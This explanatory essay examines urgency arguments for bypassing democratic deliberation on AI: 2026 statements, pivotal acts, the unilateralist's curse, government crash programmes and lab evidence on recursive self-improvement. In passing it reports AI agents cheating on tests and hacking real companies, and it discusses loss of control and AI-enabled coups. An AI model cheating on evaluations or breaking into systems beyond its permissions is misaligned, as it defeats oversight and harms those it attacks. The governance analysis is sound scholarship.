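# Urgency arguments for bypassing democratic deliberation on AI

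## What the urgency argument says

An urgency argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that the technology leaves too little time for the ordinary democratic process, so a smaller body, such as a president, an agency, a panel of experts or a few companies, may decide instead. People use the argument both to restrict AI and to speed it up.

The prominent statement "We Must Act Now" comes close to the urgency argument without quite making it. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published the four-sentence text on 13 July 2026. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore "act now" to understand the change and build institutions to steer it. In the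 organisers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." By 15 July the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the early signatories included the chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI.

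The political theorist Hélène Landemore works on citizens' assemblies, bodies of people chosen by lot who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts the warning ("All of it is true") but objects to the list of people who are to act on it. The statement mentions society only once, as a beneficiary. Landemore finds the same gap in two widely discussed forecasts. In "AI 2027", a month-by-month story of a race to superintelligence, the public is a population for elites to protect. In "Europe 2031", which gives Europe until the end of the summer to turn its AI policy around, the public is at best an audience to mobilise. Landemore ends the essay with the question "Who is 'we'?" Landemore does not dispute that time may be short, and therefore proposes a fast online consultation.

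Read strictly, the statement does not call for bypassing anyone, since many policymakers are elected and parliaments can create institutions. Korinek, a professor at the business school UVA Darden, helped organise the statement, and the school presented it as one contribution to an unsettled debate (UVA Darden, 2026).

That September, a group of state legislators went further in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They had sponsored what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. After reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies, they asked the leading labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with outside verification. They argued that AI's advance is "likely to exceed the current speed of government action" and that the labs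 have the expertise. Elected lawmakers were therefore asking private companies to settle a public question because the law might come too late. They added that they did not mean the framework to replace legislation, so even they stopped short of the urgency argument's full conclusion.

### The argument in six steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A dangerous AI capability will arrive by some time T.
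2. Ordinary democratic process takes longer than T.
3. The harm would be grave and hard to reverse.
4. A smaller body can act in time and will choose well enough.
5. No faster inclusive process would do, and neither would authority granted in advance.
6. So the smaller body may act alone.

Let T be the time until the capability arrives, s the time the smaller body needs to act, and f the time needed by the fastest acceptable alternative, which could be a quicker inclusive process or the use of authority already granted. The argument works only if s < T < f. It fails if T is very short. If the capability is six weeks away and an agency needs six months to write a rule, the agency will also be too late. If T is ten years, the outer figure in the economists' statement, five US Congresses will have had time to act. Since nobody knows T, a careful version of the argument is about the probability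 that T falls between s and f.

T is also partly a matter of choice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Slowing down would move T, so anyone who treats the date as fixed has already ruled out that option.

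The usual evidence for step 2 is legislative inaction. Cappelletti (2026) wrote that September, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that Congress had "so far done little to rein in the AI industry". But Congress can fail to act for reasons other than slowness. President Donald Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, and lawmakers could not agree even on modest rules. If Congress did little because most members did not support doing more, extra time would not have helped, and an official who acts alone in that situation is overruling the legislature. Meanwhile, the sponsors of the state laws had succeeded in getting them enacted. Some critics also deny that slowness is a defect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for "strategic slowness", on the grounds that speed can be a way to avoid accountability and consolidate power.

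Step 3 claims that the harm would be both grave and hard to reverse, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for both. Semafor reported an MIT survey in which 272 experts put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome before 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 categories of risk. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved a million deaths, civilisation-scale harm, or $100 billion in losses. Losing $100 billion is grave, but economies recover from losses of that size. The survey therefore supports "grave" much better than "hard to reverse", and the argument against deciding later depends on irreversibility.

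The trouble with step 4 is that a decision made in time can still be a bad one. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, mocked the economists' statement for asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". One of the statement's organisers, Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR, had partly conceded the point in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release, saying "we are driving in the fog". This uncertainty is a reason to start preparing early, which supports Korinek's remark about certainty, but it somewhat weakens step 4 because it is also a reason to doubt that any small group knows what to do. There is also a conflict of interest, since experts told the Associated Press that the firms sounding the alarm want to set the terms of their own safety rules, in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

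Step 5 is often left out. The state legislators compared the pace of AI with the "current" speed of government, but did not say how fast a government could move if it tried. In replying to the economists, Landemore in effect denies step 5 while accepting most of the earlier steps.

The first five steps do not logically entail step 6. It also requires the principle that averting a grave harm can justify deciding for people without asking them. Most people accept something like this for a fire brigade, but that does not settle how far the principle extends. The phrase "may act alone" also leaves open how long the permission lasts, what it covers, and who can undo the decision afterwards.

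### Deliberation, participation, technocracy and emergency power

Deliberation is collective decision-making in which participants exchange reasons and evidence before they decide; Weinberg (2026) calls it "reasoned public exchange". Participation is broader and means having any part in the decision, through a vote, a hearing or a consultation. Merino (2026), in *Anti-data center ballot measures on track to go 40-1*, reports that local ballot measures to restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, were on track to pass by 40 to 1 in November 2026. The tally reflects participation but doesn't show how much the voters deliberated. A citizens' assembly of a hundred people, by contrast, involves deliberation but little public participation. An official who sets aside a ballot result is therefore mainly bypassing participation, while one who declines to convene an assembly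 is mainly bypassing deliberation.

Technocracy is rule by people chosen for their expertise rather than by election or lot. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, say that the writers Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark favour technocratic, expert-led governance of AI, "sidelining broader democratic deliberation". They say this in passing, in a review of earlier literature, so it is weak evidence of what either writer would defend. The standard objection to technocracy is that knowing about a technology does not make someone an expert on what to do with it. Claudia Chwalisz opened a speech in Brussels with this objection, borrowing a line from the physicist Richard Feynman that scientific knowledge "does not carry instructions on how to use it". The speech is summarised in demnext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*.

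Emergency power is legal authority that a government normally lacks and may use once someone with the right to do so has declared an emergency. Unlike technocracy, which concerns who decides, it concerns when the ordinary rules stop applying. A group of AI companies that agreed on a pace for everyone would fit neither description, because no public body would have chosen them for their expertise or given them the authority by statute.

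### Three things people call shortcuts

Suppose a government fears that a new model could help people make biological weapons. It could skip deliberation and ban the model by decree tomorrow. Of the three options here, only this one is a shortcut in the strict sense, meaning a decision procedure that leaves out public participation or legislative deliberation to save time.

The government could instead speed up deliberation, with an emergency session of parliament or a citizens' assembly that meets online within weeks. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) says that structured forms of public input take a lot of participants' time, and that language models might help by summarising contributions and finding statements that many people support. Weinberg thinks such tools could allow good dialogue among tens of thousands of people where dozens took part before. But *AI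 Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that the work of understanding other people and revising one's own view "cannot be compressed" without losing the change in preferences that gives deliberation its democratic value. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because organisers spend many of the months on recruiting, translating and summarising, and that work can be shortened without reducing the hours each person spends listening and thinking.

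The legislature could also have delegated authority in advance, under limits. It would then have deliberated earlier, about when somebody may act quickly. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme of this kind for companies, in which a model's failure on a test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 applies the same idea at an earlier stage. Its 1,224 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI down, so that society would have an "option to buy time". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, points out that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

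The looser the limits on delegated power, the closer delegation comes to skipping deliberation. If the trigger is "an emergency", and the person who gains the power also decides when there is one, the earlier deliberation settled very little. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, limits how long the power lasts but doesn't fix a vague trigger.

### The same premises, put to four uses

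Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares three different programmes that appeared over two days in July 2026 in response to the same alarm about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted powerful AI in as many hands as possible, to guard against control by a few companies and governments. The lab employees wanted to slow AI development.

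The case for a pause follows the six steps most closely. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Yet the most sweeping proposal to act on such fears goes through Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who accept something like steps 1 and 3, are trying to pass a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass.

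For those who want to race ahead of China, the dangerous capability is a rival's, and T is the date the rival gets it. In May 2026 Trump dropped a planned executive order on AI to protect the American lead, according to The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China* (2026). His former adviser David Sacks also treats the race as a reason not to regulate, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon had already ordered in January that the newest models be put into use within 30 days of their public release. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, took that rule as a sign of a wider worry about whether democracies, with their deliberative safeguards, can keep up.

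The premises can also be used to argue for centralising AI. If the danger is many competing labs, one solution is to put a single authority in charge. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that people focused on existential risk push for centralised control, but in the text they examined, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for an international halt or strict regulation. Central control over whether anyone builds a system is different from one central project to build it. Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, fears a partnership of government and big AI companies "under the guise of safety". Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported that Amodei and Altman told the council in September that the power of AI should not end up in one company or country.

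The urgency argument is also made against local laws. In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), former senators Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad counted more than 300 American communities with moratoriums or bans on data centres, and called outright bans "an existential threat to American competitiveness and national security". They want Congress to replace the patchwork of state rules with a single framework, and agencies to fast-track permits. Trump had already signed an order against state AI rules in December 2025, which Gizmodo says he justified by national and economic security. Congress still deliberates when it overrides the states by statute, but a president can issue an executive order without that deliberation. The bipartisan House draft described in Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)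 also has a time limit. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The premises, if true, bear on who may decide and when, but not on what to decide. They can also justify action by two bodies with opposing aims. A president could cite the race with China to set aside a state's AI safety law while that state's legislators cite the speed of AI to make the labs slow down, and the six steps don't establish which should prevail. A pause does have one advantage over racing, because it can give the ordinary process time to catch up, whereas racing uses up that time. The advantage lasts only if somebody uses the time to deliberate. Chambliss and Conrad would answer that a ban in America "does not stop AI from being built".

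Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. Forecasts and measurements of AI capability bear on step 1, and the record of lawmaking on step 2. Step 3 depends on estimates of risk and on conceptual work about what makes a harm irreversible. Theories of who decides better, histories of emergency government and cross-national statistics are all relevant to step 4. Evidence on lobbying is relevant too, because a body with money at stake may make choices that mainly benefit itself. For step 5, the evidence is deliberative exercises and existing emergency statutes. Step 6 is a moral and constitutional question. Surveys can show what people would tolerate, but not whether it would be legitimate.

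## Pivotal acts and crash programmes: the case for acting without consent

The economists and state legislators of 2026 did not say that a small body should act alone, but some earlier writers on AI risk came closer to saying so. They disagree about who that body would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky had in mind whichever project first builds a sufficiently powerful AI, while Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over.

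### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves it for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later." It compares AI research to dealing from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be well worth having but wouldn't count. A cure for cancer wouldn't count either, because the dealing would go on as before. The definition is strict because researchers looking for grants could otherwise connect almost any project to human survival through a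 long enough chain of small effects.

A pivotal act need not involve force. One of Arbital's examples is copying fifty researchers into software that runs 10,000 times faster than they do, so that they could spend decades or centuries working on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Another is a limited AI that keeps hostile superintelligences from arising. In conversation, people have come to use the term more for stopping or delaying other people's projects. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticises stretching it to cover anything that gains a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if somebody also has a plan for using that time to bring about a lasting good outcome.

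In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that while only one or a few actors have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task, they must use it to do something big enough to prevent anybody else from building an unsafe one. He thinks that nobody is on course to make a powerful AGI safe in time. The leading project can't solve this by holding back, since chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leader can destroy the world, he writes, five others will be able to. Building something weak and harmless doesn't help either, because it doesn't stop the next lab. He writes that "There are no pivotal weak acts," because anything powerful enough to stop the others is itself dangerous.

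Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is destroying the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this, and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required because every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of politically acceptable ideas. He expects that to continue. If he is right, lack of time isn't really what rules the public out, because a legislature with ten years to deliberate would still refuse. *AGI Ruin* argues that somebody must carry out a pivotal act and that nobody is on course to be able to. Most of it lists reasons why a lab that tried would probably kill everyone, so it is an odd support for step 4 of the urgency argument, the claim that the smaller body will choose well enough.

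### Critch's reply

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had argued against this way of thinking a couple of months earlier in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). The piece sets out an argument that Critch had heard from dozens of people. According to that argument, AGI could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build it safely lets other projects run, one of them will eventually build an unsafe AGI. The first group should therefore use its AGI to shut the others down by force.

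Critch accepts both premises, with the amendment that the world, rather than the group, lets the other projects run. Critch argues that well before AGI, a company will probably have developed surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help with regulation. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the group was never the only one able to act.

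Critch's other objection applies even if the act never takes place. He argues that a lab planning a pivotal act must hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and that these people will be hard to manage and hard for others to work with. Staff leave, and word of the plan gets out. Other labs then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they rush to build powerful AI first and take more risks. If Critch is right, the plan makes powerful AI arrive sooner, which worsens the time pressure used to justify it.

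Critch thinks that humanity should have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but that the companies that build AGI shouldn't be the ones planning to develop this capability.

One commenter thought Critch had missed the real disagreement. People who talk about pivotal acts, the commenter argued, imagine a world in which they are worried and most institutions are not, and telling them that this is the UN's job doesn't help if they can't make the UN care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. The evidence since 2022 on how far institutions can be persuaded is mixed. The state legislators who got frontier AI laws passed had been persuaded, but even they turned to the labs because they feared government would be too slow.

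Another commenter argued from Covid-19 that a shock may change officials' priorities, even though it doesn't make them smarter. In the commenter's view, somebody who already had vaccine factories and trial designs ready could have won approval much faster. This supports preparing early rather than acting alone.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch called the alternative a "pivotal process", in which many institutions share the work of bringing about the same large change of course. Critch's example is a worldwide system that would detect AI agents running out of control and shut down the machines they run on. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. Critch thinks a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because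 it alarms fewer people, but doesn't predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example only sounded less scary because Critch had left it vague, without saying who would monitor every computer or what would happen to countries that refused. This seems right as a criticism of the example, but it doesn't affect Critch's point about fear and racing, which depends on who is acting rather than how drastic the result is. A pivotal process can also exclude the public, since a dozen security agencies and AI companies could carry one out without a vote in any parliament. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on how each participant reaches its decision.

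### Ten well-meaning actors

There is a statistical reason to worry about people who act alone, even when they mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who all want the common good and could each take some drastic step alone. Each agent estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The step therefore happens whenever the most optimistic agent favours it, and the more agents there are, the more optimistic that one is likely to be.

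Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and each of N agents has an independent probability p of judging it good. The probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten agents each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance is 10% with one agent, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. If the ten instead took a majority vote, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000.

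Real errors are rarely independent. AI labs read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes move both the 65% and the majority's tiny figure towards 10%. The 65% is also the chance that somebody acts given that the act is harmful, so it doesn't measure how often pivotal acts would be harmful.

The same calculation supports the fear that leads people to pivotal acts. Suppose the harmful step is switching on an unsafe AI that its developer believes to be safe. If ten labs each have a 10% chance of making this mistake, there is again a 65% chance that at least one does, which puts a number on the second premise of the argument Critch heard. The calculation also applies to vetoes. If a good treaty needs ten signatures and each government has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 65% chance of failing. A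 pivotal process that any one participant can block has the same problem.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", by which agents in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could pool their information, defer to existing law or hold a vote. An arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would also remove the bias, but it wouldn't protect against that person's bad judgement. The curse is therefore a problem for self-appointed actors, but doesn't by itself favour democracy over a single authorised official. Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should have a vote, but leave the question open. Polling only the capable agents looks wrong if two of the three favour a step that nearly all of the millions of people it affects oppose.

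They also concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend people who act alone. But Ellsberg gave the public something to deliberate about, whereas a lab that disables its rivals settles the matter before anyone else can discuss it.

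### The vulnerable world

Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national law only moves the problem to the level of countries, because the country most in favour of a risky step is then the most likely to allow it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what it would take to prevent this. It compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn and cannot put back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have made them from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass.

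The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

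The general remedy would be far stronger preventive policing, which means constant surveillance, together with effective global governance. Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because agreements take time to explain, negotiate and set up, and holdouts can delay them for decades. Protection could be needed soon after a danger becomes obvious, or even before. If somebody posts a dangerous discovery online, there might be only hours or days to respond.

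With only hours to act, neither a legislature nor a president acting alone could build a surveillance system. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, while admitting that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". A legislature could debate such a system at length before anyone built it, so the timing argument on its own supports earlier deliberation.

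The need for secrecy is harder to reconcile with democratic deliberation than the need for speed. In the easy nuclear bomb thought experiment, the government can't tell people why it is banning physics research, because explaining the ban would reveal how to make the bomb. More time wouldn't make an open debate possible. The same problem arises with some dangerous things AI might help people make, but much less with the question of who should control AI, which companies, their employees and legislators already debate in public.

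Bostrom also remarks that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The paper explicitly gives no verdict on whether stronger surveillance or global governance would be good overall, so this remark isn't an endorsement. The policing it describes targets acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, and building advanced AI isn't one of them. Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as a problem of bad incentives among powerful actors, which calls for coordination between them more than for surveillance of citizens.

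### A government crash programme

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that some form of US government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner's case is partly about who should hold power. He argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that democracies put elected governments in charge of weapons. He therefore sees leaving it to company chiefs as the radical option. He also argues that private labs can't protect their models from Chinese spies. The rest of his case is about speed. Regulation might suit a slower technology, but he expects an "insane year" in which the situation changes every week and somebody must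 decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while a rival catches up. He thinks this would be "more like fighting a war" than like writing safety standards.

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, not normative. But in the same chapter he calls the project "the only sane one" of the available options, and predicting that a government will do something doesn't give it permission to do it. His proposal leaves Congress some role, since it would have to supply the money. In a footnote he also suggests Senate confirmation for key officials, because Congress knew nothing of the wartime atomic programme and "We probably shouldn't repeat that here". Ordinary citizens, however, would have little say over work done in secret.

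The chapter's best evidence that governments can move fast counts against step 2 of the urgency argument, that ordinary process takes too long. In early 2020 hardly anyone in authority took Covid-19 seriously, and a few weeks later Congress had appropriated more than 10% of national income. The response was late and crude, as Aschenbrenner says, but the legislature was part of it, and disbelief had caused the delay, not the legislative process.

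Some writers doubt that there will be a Manhattan Project for AGI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that if AGI becomes an ingredient in thousands of products, as "intelligence on tap", governments can keep their military secrets without controlling the whole industry. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by 21 May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed, although the deadlines for some of these predictions run to 2028. In case such a project does go ahead, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists seven safety features for it and gives first priority to continually assessing how hard alignment is.

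### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race of this kind defeats itself. They grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the work was finished. If the rival hadn't noticed the stakes, the US would be safe from attack, but there would be no race to win. The US could try to hide the project, but that is unlikely to work at such a scale. If the rival held off because it expected to win, the race would be too close to leave spare time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

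A decisive advantage would also create dangers at home. Rivals could match a gradual improvement, so the advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, which is when methods of controlling AI are most likely to fail. If those methods do work, the few people in control gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and they would have gained it quickly, in secret and without public input. Aschenbrenner relies on the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders as safeguards. But in the same chapter he warns that a company chief could stage a coup without the employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. An official whose soldiers and analysts were mostly AI would be in the same position.

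Advocates of racing often reply that none of this matters if the other side will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman answer with a model from game theory, the trust dilemma. Suppose two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which doesn't fit their description.) Each state then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and with these numbers it should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that the other will is above one in nine.

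The low threshold depends on the illustrative numbers chosen. If racing while the rival held back were worth 9 points, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back too. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. The result therefore depends heavily on how good it would be to win. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the US thinks the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. Inspections that brought the chance of China building it below 10% would reverse the decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge,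 these arguments don't count against America keeping a general lead in technology, because that doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

*AGI Ruin* had allowed for something similar. Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the powerful only delays the danger unless both hardware and software progress halt worldwide. MIRI has since moved towards that exception by calling for an international halt or strict regulation. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, links to MIRI's policy page when arguing that major countries should sign a treaty not to build dangerous AI. Dickens doubts that milder plans would be easier. One such plan, giving everyone steadily better AI so that nobody gets too far ahead, would also require a binding agreement, chip monitoring and a way to shut down data centres if one party cheated.

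A treaty is slower than a pivotal act, and everything Bostrom says about holdouts applies to it. But governments have to agree to a treaty, and in many countries a legislature has to approve it, which gives the public at least an indirect say. Dickens wishes people could vote directly on whether companies may build unsafe, self-improving superintelligence.

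## Forecasts and measurements: how little time is there?

Treaties, crash programmes and pivotal acts all have to be completed within T, the time until a dangerous capability arrives. Much of the alarm in late 2026 is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released some evidence on it that autumn. AI clearly does more of the work at these companies than it did a year earlier, but it is less clear how much faster AI is improving as a result.

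### What the labs measure

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and only later to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how well it predicts. A tester gives the model text it has not seen, notes the probability p that it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

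A language model with lower loss is better at predicting the next token. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

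The steep line covers less than a year, and the flat one covers an unusual period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although almost three years separate them, because OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from later stages of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Loss therefore missed most of the progress of those years, so a sevenfold change in its slope does not mean that the pace of AI progress changed sevenfold.

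The bend may also have a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI was catching up. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), it was close to common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the company's Greg Brockman described the model that arrived in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this is right, the slope should flatten again once OpenAI has caught up. The commenter doesn't claim to know that it is right, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

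OpenAI also tracks how often its agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier reviews the sessions, estimates how long a person would have taken and judges whether the agent succeeded. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

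Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the figures don't describe a random sample of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures like these, because whatever is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. For example, if agents did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast.

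METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on months of inside access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the speedup.

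Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in that report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the rate of AI progress is more significant than it sounds. Capability here means training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Discovering better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if both matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra adds something for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times, near the 12 times that Anthropic's staff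 informally report. If the speed-up compounds, what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Whether the speedup compounds depends on its cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when "reasoning" models arrived. Agents were still too weak then to have helped much. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain from the same kind of training a year later. The industry as a whole has not sped up twice. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures, based on a coding test with five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration.

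The evidence that might settle this is not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways anyway. A legislature considering whether to stand aside because of these findings could not examine the main reasons for them. Staff impressions are a poor substitute for that evidence. An earlier trial by METR (2026) found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20% in the first half of 2025. METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but so many programmers refused to work without AI that METR no longer trusted the result and thought it probably understated the speed-up.

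In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Its engineers' work had nonetheless changed rapidly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes that were largely AI's work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, although about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

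In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements are compatible if he meant that AI now helps with many parts of the work, which can happen while the overall pace holds steady. Things may also have changed by late November. The company has an interest in both statements, since a safety report that finds no acceleration spares it awkward questions, and a chief who talks about self-improvement makes its products sound impressive.

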